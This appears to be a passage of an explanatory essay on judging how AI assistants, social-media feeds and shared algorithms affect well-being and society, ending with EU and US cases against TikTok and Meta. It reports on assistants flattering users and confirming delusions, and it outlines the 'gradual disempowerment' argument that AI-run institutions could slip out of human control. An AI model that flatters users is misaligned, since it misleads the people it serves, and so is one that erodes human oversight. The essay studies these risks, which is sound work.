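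An assistant that disagreed with people produced a more lasting benefit. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The same technology can therefore confirm delusions or dispel them, depending partly on how developers or researchers have instructed it.

Personal advice has a weaker record. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a trial whose title states the result, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. Following advice is a sign of trust, and the ratings for flattering assistants show how easily people can trust an assistant without benefiting from it.

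Tutoring shows why the timing of the measurement matters. A pupil who gets instant help with her homework will probably finish more of it and rate the assistant highly. But in an experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues described to parents, students with unrestricted access to AI did worse on a later test without it. A tutor that gives hints and makes the pupil do the work could instead improve her score on such a test.

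Most of the experiments in this section concern companionship or personal advice. They provide little evidence about other uses, such as fixing a spreadsheet or understanding a letter from the hospital. Practical uses like these may largely explain the high value Americans put on keeping their AI tools, although people would also find a flattering assistant hard to give up.

### What developers aim for and what would show benefit

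OpenAI's two posts list the kinds of signal it trains on but not their weights. When it tests a new version on a small group of users, it looks at thumbs-up ratings, direct comparisons between answers and "usage patterns". Neither post mentions advertising or a target for return visits, so the posts don't show how far such goals influence the model. Both subscriptions and advertising could reward flattery, because subscribers have to renew and advertisers pay more when people keep coming back.

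Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. The GPT-4o episode only partly supports this. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it in tests, but withdrew it within days. A company can lose customers if people stop trusting its answers, which gives it a reason to reduce flattery, especially flattery that people notice.

Developers could publish better evidence without revealing their training methods. The table compares what a user can report immediately with a result that would show whether the assistant helped.

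| Use | What the user can report at once | What would show a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | The explanation was clear | A better score on a later test without the assistant |
| Mental-health support | She feels calmer | Fewer symptoms weeks later |
| Health advice | The answer was reassuring | She got the right care at the right time |
| A quarrel with a friend | She feels understood | Both friends think things have improved |

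Each result would need to be compared with the results of similar people who used a different version of the assistant or got help elsewhere, ideally with people assigned to the groups at random. OpenAI already compares versions like this over short periods. It could ask some of the same users a month later whether they had followed the advice and how it had turned out. Many wouldn't reply, and some would misjudge the outcome, but those who replied would know more than they did when they pressed the feedback button.

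Cheng's team has published its test of how often models side with users, and Sharma's team has released the instructions for its classifier, so other companies could report comparable figures for each new model. But both measure only harm. An assistant could score perfectly by refusing to discuss relationships at all, which wouldn't help the woman decide whether to phone her sister.

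## From separate effects to a judgement on society

Even reliable estimates of what each feed, assistant and pricing program does would not be enough to judge their overall effect on society. There is no agreed way to weigh a cancer found early against an apology that a friend never got. Effects measured in the same units can't always be added either. For example, the sum of the mood gains from leaving Facebook and from leaving Instagram wouldn't reliably predict the gain from leaving both. People who left Instagram in the trial with Meta spent the time on other apps, and someone who gave up both would have to fill the time differently.

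### Small averages in large populations

The earlier example of a 0.1 SD fall in life satisfaction showed how a small change can matter across a population. If the fall were half that size and scores followed a bell curve, the share of people more than 2 SD below the original average would rise from about 2.28% to 2.56%, which is 2.8 million more people in a population of one billion.

This calculation assumes that everyone's score falls by the same amount and does not recover. The table compares an equal fall with other invented patterns.

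| Who is affected | Average change | Share below the cut-off | Extra people per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone falls by 0.05 SD | −0.05 SD | 2.56% | 2.8 million |
| A random tenth of people fall by 0.5 SD | −0.05 SD | 2.72% | 4.4 million |
| Everyone above average falls by 0.1 SD | −0.05 SD | 2.28% | None |
| A random half fall by 0.2 SD and the rest rise by 0.2 SD | 0 | 2.49% | 2.2 million |

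An experiment that reported only averages would show the same result for the first three patterns and no effect for the fourth, even though the fourth would push 2.2 million more people below the cut-off. Counting people below a cut-off can also mislead. If the whole loss fell on people already below it, each would drop by about 2.2 SD, but the count would stay the same.

An equal shift is unlikely for social media, since the Dutch study found that patterns differed between teenagers and between apps. The rough estimate that After Babel cites does not assume an equal shift. It suggests that ending all heavy use among adolescents might prevent 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms and 15.4% of cases of anxiety symptoms, but these figures are too high if unhappiness also leads to heavy use.

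If people adapted to the system within three months, the increase of 2.8 million would be temporary. Applying an effect measured on American volunteers to a billion people elsewhere would also be a guess. The same arithmetic applies to benefits, so a system that raised everyone's score by 0.05 SD would leave about 2.6 million fewer people below the cut-off. A large headcount therefore shows that a small effect could be important, but it doesn't make the original estimate more reliable.

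### When everyone uses the same system

Studies of one system and its users can also miss what happens when many organisations adopt it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model this with two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

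Their main theorem says that, however accurate the firms' own staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should use whatever the other does, but that leaves both with worse hires on average than if neither had used it. The theorem needs two conditions:

- *Preference for the first position.* When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the candidate a ranking puts first is better on average than the one it puts second. In symbols, E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0, where π and σ are the rankings and the subscripts mark the value of the candidate in each position.
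- *Preference for weaker competition.* The firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

Suppose the pool contains a star worth 10 to either firm, a decent candidate worth 4 and many unsuitable people worth nothing. A good ranking puts the star first and the decent candidate second, and a bad one puts unsuitable people in both places. A firm's own staff produce a good ranking 50% of the time, independently of the other firm's staff. The algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives a firm's average benefit.

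| The firm's choice | Other firm relies on its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on its staff | 4.25 | 4.10 |
| Use the algorithm | 5.10 | 4.20 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both use it and get 4.20 each. They would have got 4.25 each if both had relied on their staff. One firm may still find the star if the other's staff overlook her, but both firms miss her if the shared algorithm overlooks her.

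The loss in this example is only about 1%, and it disappears if the algorithm improves. With a good ranking 70% of the time, each firm would get 4.90. The theorem proves that a harmful level of accuracy exists, but not that any hiring software on sale is at that level. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total welfare such a market can lose. It concludes that monoculture "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare in markets that fit its model, but leaves open whether the same is true in other models of monoculture.

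Kleinberg and Raghavan measure social welfare by the quality of the people hired, which leaves out what happens to the other applicants. In the example, the star's chance of getting a job falls from 75% to 60% when both firms switch to the algorithm, while the decent candidate's rises from 25% to 60%. These changes nearly cancel out in the quality of the firms' hires, so the measure barely reflects the star's loss. If hundreds of firms used the same algorithm, a good applicant whom it misjudged could be shut out of a whole occupation.

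Assistants from rival companies could in principle give people a second opinion, but their answers are often alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked language models open-ended questions with many good answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most replies were versions of two ideas, time as a river and time as a weaver. This shows that the models resemble one another, but not that people's writing has become more alike. Testing that would require comparing what people write with and without an assistant.

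Something similar may be happening in science. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower. This may be because AI works best where there is already plenty of data, which attracts researchers to the same questions.

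The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the extra papers, because ambitious scientists in rich laboratories may adopt new tools first. A narrower range of topics could also be an improvement if the neglected ones were unpromising. But if one of those would have become the next important field, no individual scientist's publication record would show the loss.

### What national trends can show

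If separate effects can't be added up, an alternative is to look at a national measure, such as average happiness, trust in other people or productivity. These measures include effects between users, which most trials leave out, but they also reflect everything else that happened in the country at the time.

Small effects are hard to see in national survey averages. Suppose life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and a new system lowers it by 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.1 points. If a survey asks 1,000 people each year, chance alone can easily produce a difference of nearly 0.2 points between two years. With 10,000 people a year, statisticians could detect the fall, but they still couldn't attribute it to the system if rents had gone up in the same year. A steady average wouldn't show that the system was harmless, because rising wages might have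 hidden the damage.

National trends can at least rule out some extreme claims. If average life satisfaction stayed level while nearly everyone started using an app, the app can't have lowered each user's score by a full point unless something else raised scores by about as much over the same period. A survey question asked the same way for decades can also show that a problem began before the technology people blame for it.

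Researchers can learn more if the system reaches some places or industries before others. If happiness falls first in the towns that get an app first, then in other towns when the app reaches them, rising rents nationwide become a less convincing explanation. As After Babel points out, such natural experiments can cover longer periods than randomised trials and include effects on the people around each user, but it is harder to isolate the cause. Researchers could study productivity in the same way, by comparing industries that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late. Early adopters may already have been growing faster, though, so researchers would need figures from before adoption.

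It isn't always clear whether a change is good or bad. Less trust in other people is probably a loss, but less trust in a government might be a loss or might mean that voters have found out about a scandal. Some AI researchers worry that productivity could rise for years while people lose their influence over how the economy is run.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that society could stop serving people even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument has six main claims, in outline:

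1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
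5. Trouble spreads from one institution to another, since a company can use its wealth to influence the law and then use the law to get richer.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people could lose control of their future and perhaps even the means to survive.

Much of the argument depends on the third claim. People can buy coffee mainly because somebody pays them to work, and companies grow and ship it because those customers have money. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP and that labour's share has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If companies paid for AI instead of workers, households would have less to spend and companies would have less reason to make what households want.

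A government could tax the profits from AI and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem to the state. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and cooperative. If the government instead got its money from a few AI companies and paid everyone's income, citizens would depend on it much more than it depended on them.

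Competition could bring this about without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its neighbours. In the milder version, people stay rich and GDP grows quickly, but people make a shrinking share of the decisions. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many of the things people need become hard for them to afford.

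An obvious reason to doubt the argument is that new technology has usually made people better off in the long run. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the more complex ones, whereas AI could eventually do nearly all mental work better than people. That is a forecast about AI, so the history of earlier machines can't prove or disprove it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for half their work, workers and taxpayers would keep much of their influence.

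Pensioners fit the argument less well. They do little paid work, but governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. People can evidently keep some influence without being needed as workers. But pensioners live in countries that still need their children's work, and most workers expect to be old one day. Pensioners' position might be less secure in a country that needed hardly anybody's work.

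Governments, markets and public opinion often correct one another, but these checks can fail for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence both policy and culture. The checks can also recover, as they did when many governments eventually restricted smoking.

Researchers can't yet test the whole prediction, but they can look for early signs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring:

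- AI's share of GDP, separately from the shares of labour and capital
- the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision
- the share of widely consumed content that AI creates, and how common close relationships with AI are
- the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services, and how complex new laws are

Some of these measures would be hard to interpret. Laws were getting longer before anyone used a chatbot to draft them, and a manager who always accepts an AI's recommendation is still officially the decision-maker. A long decline in labour's share of GDP would be a warning, but automation and weak unions can also cause one. The most useful measure might be how often people manage to overrule a system when they disagree with it.

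### Deciding before the evidence is complete

Regulators and courts have to make decisions before these questions are resolved. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that they should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve this, rather than whether it is aligned in the abstract. He separates three sources of trouble: a badly chosen objective, information that one side has and the other lacks, and conflicts between the people the system affects. Fixing one doesn't fix the others. For example, a company could publish every detail of how its feed works and still favour advertisers over teenagers.

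Waiting is risky because products change faster than researchers can study them. Bernard notes that the Dutch researchers collected their data in the first half of 2023 and published their study in December 2025. Acting early is also risky, since a rule may remove something many people enjoy to prevent a harm that turns out to be small.

The EU and American courts divide these risks differently. The table shows the status of the EU cases as of November 2026 and the American cases as of late August 2026.

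| Case | Harm alleged | What has to be shown | Who has to show it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and TikTok, February | The app's design encourages compulsive use | TikTok failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk | TikTok must assess the risk; the European Commission must establish a breach | Preliminary finding |
| EU and TikTok, November | The "For You" feed leads people into harmful "rabbit holes" | The same | The same | Preliminary finding |
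| KGM, Los Angeles | One person's addiction to social media | The companies are more likely than not responsible for that person's harm | The person suing | Jury awarded $6 million |
| New Mexico | Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and hid what it knew about sexual exploitation | Meta more likely than not broke the law | The state | State won; Meta disputes the verdict |
| Dozens of other states | Meta designed its apps to addict children and misled the public | The same | The states | Settlement awaiting court approval |

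### The EU's test of systemic risk

The European Union's Digital Services Act, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their own design at least once a year, and before they launch any feature likely to affect those risks critically. They must consider how severe and probable each risk is. According to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the risks include serious harm to people's "physical and mental well-being", and companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute to them.

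The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that TikTok made a particular teenager ill. The article on risk assessment also sets no minimum effect size. A rare but severe harm can count even if the average user feels no different. This makes the test more suitable than an average for judging a system that helps some people and badly hurts others.

A harm may not have to be a medical condition either. In *Social media and mental harms under the Digital Services Act*, Pałka and Ilczuk (2026) argue that the law protects individual mental well-being, public mental health and the right to mental integrity. They cite research estimating that about 7% of adolescents in 29 countries meet clinical criteria for problematic social media use, and a survey in which 57% of British girls and 37% of British boys agreed that they thought they were addicted. The two figures cover different groups, but they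 suggest that a regulator who counts only diagnosable cases will see a much smaller problem.

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission relied on TikTok's documents and data, published research and interviews with experts. It suggested remedies including phasing out infinite scroll and introducing effective breaks. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

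The November finding goes further because it concerns the objective itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even material about sadness or body image. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to users' explicit preferences. TikTok says the findings are inaccurate and that it already gives people direct control. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials believe this is the world's first enforcement action against engagement-based recommendation.

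In effect, the regulators are asking TikTok to give more weight to stated preferences than to revealed ones. Meta's test with Facebook's short videos suggests that this needn't reduce engagement. But relying on stated preferences wouldn't protect a girl who explicitly asks for weight-loss videos, so TikTok would probably also have to limit how many similar videos she sees in a row.

One weakness of making companies assess their own risks is that they also decide where to look. Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that many assessments concentrated on what users post and neglected the platform's design. The assessments for Facebook and Instagram, for example, discussed well-being without seriously considering how Meta's own features might encourage harmful use. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*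 (2026) criticises the regulators' work, calling the first annual report by the European Board for Digital Services, which advises on enforcement, largely a descriptive compilation.

TikTok can still inspect the evidence and reply before any final decision. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker mentions reports that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

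### American verdicts and settlements

In American civil cases, the plaintiff normally has to show that their claim is more likely true than false. Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury deliberated for more than 40 hours before finding Meta and YouTube liable in the KGM case. That verdict concerns one person, so it is compatible with an average effect near zero. A small average effect would also be no defence against a claim by someone who could prove that she was badly hurt.

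States can also sue over what a company knew and what it told the public, which doesn't require an estimate of the average effect on mood. According to Boston 25 News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, in March 2026 a New Mexico jury found thousands of violations by Meta, which led to a $375 million penalty. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

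The largest case ended without a verdict when Meta settled with 47 states in the second week of a trial in Oakland, California. Some reports put the total at $17 billion and others at up to $18 billion, including a separate $1 billion deal with Texas. About $5.3 billion of it depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms. Spread over ten years, $17 billion is less than 1% a year of Meta's 2025 revenue, which The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) gives as $201 billion. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the payments far too small. About 1,200 school district cases were still active.

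A settlement shows that both sides preferred its terms to a verdict, so it is weak evidence about harm, but the changes it requires may produce better evidence later. CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* lists changes including a two-hour daily limit for teenagers, a block on their feeds at night and muted notifications during school hours. Most young adults in the earlier experiments ignored the limits researchers set, but limits that the app enforces are harder to ignore.

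Meta says the protections will only really work if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but it may be right, because a teenager who reaches her limit on Instagram can open another app. An independent auditor will assess how well the safety features work, which would require tracking what teenagers do after Instagram locks them out and comparing them with similar teenagers who don't yet have a limit. Introducing the limits in some states a few months before others would make that comparison possible.
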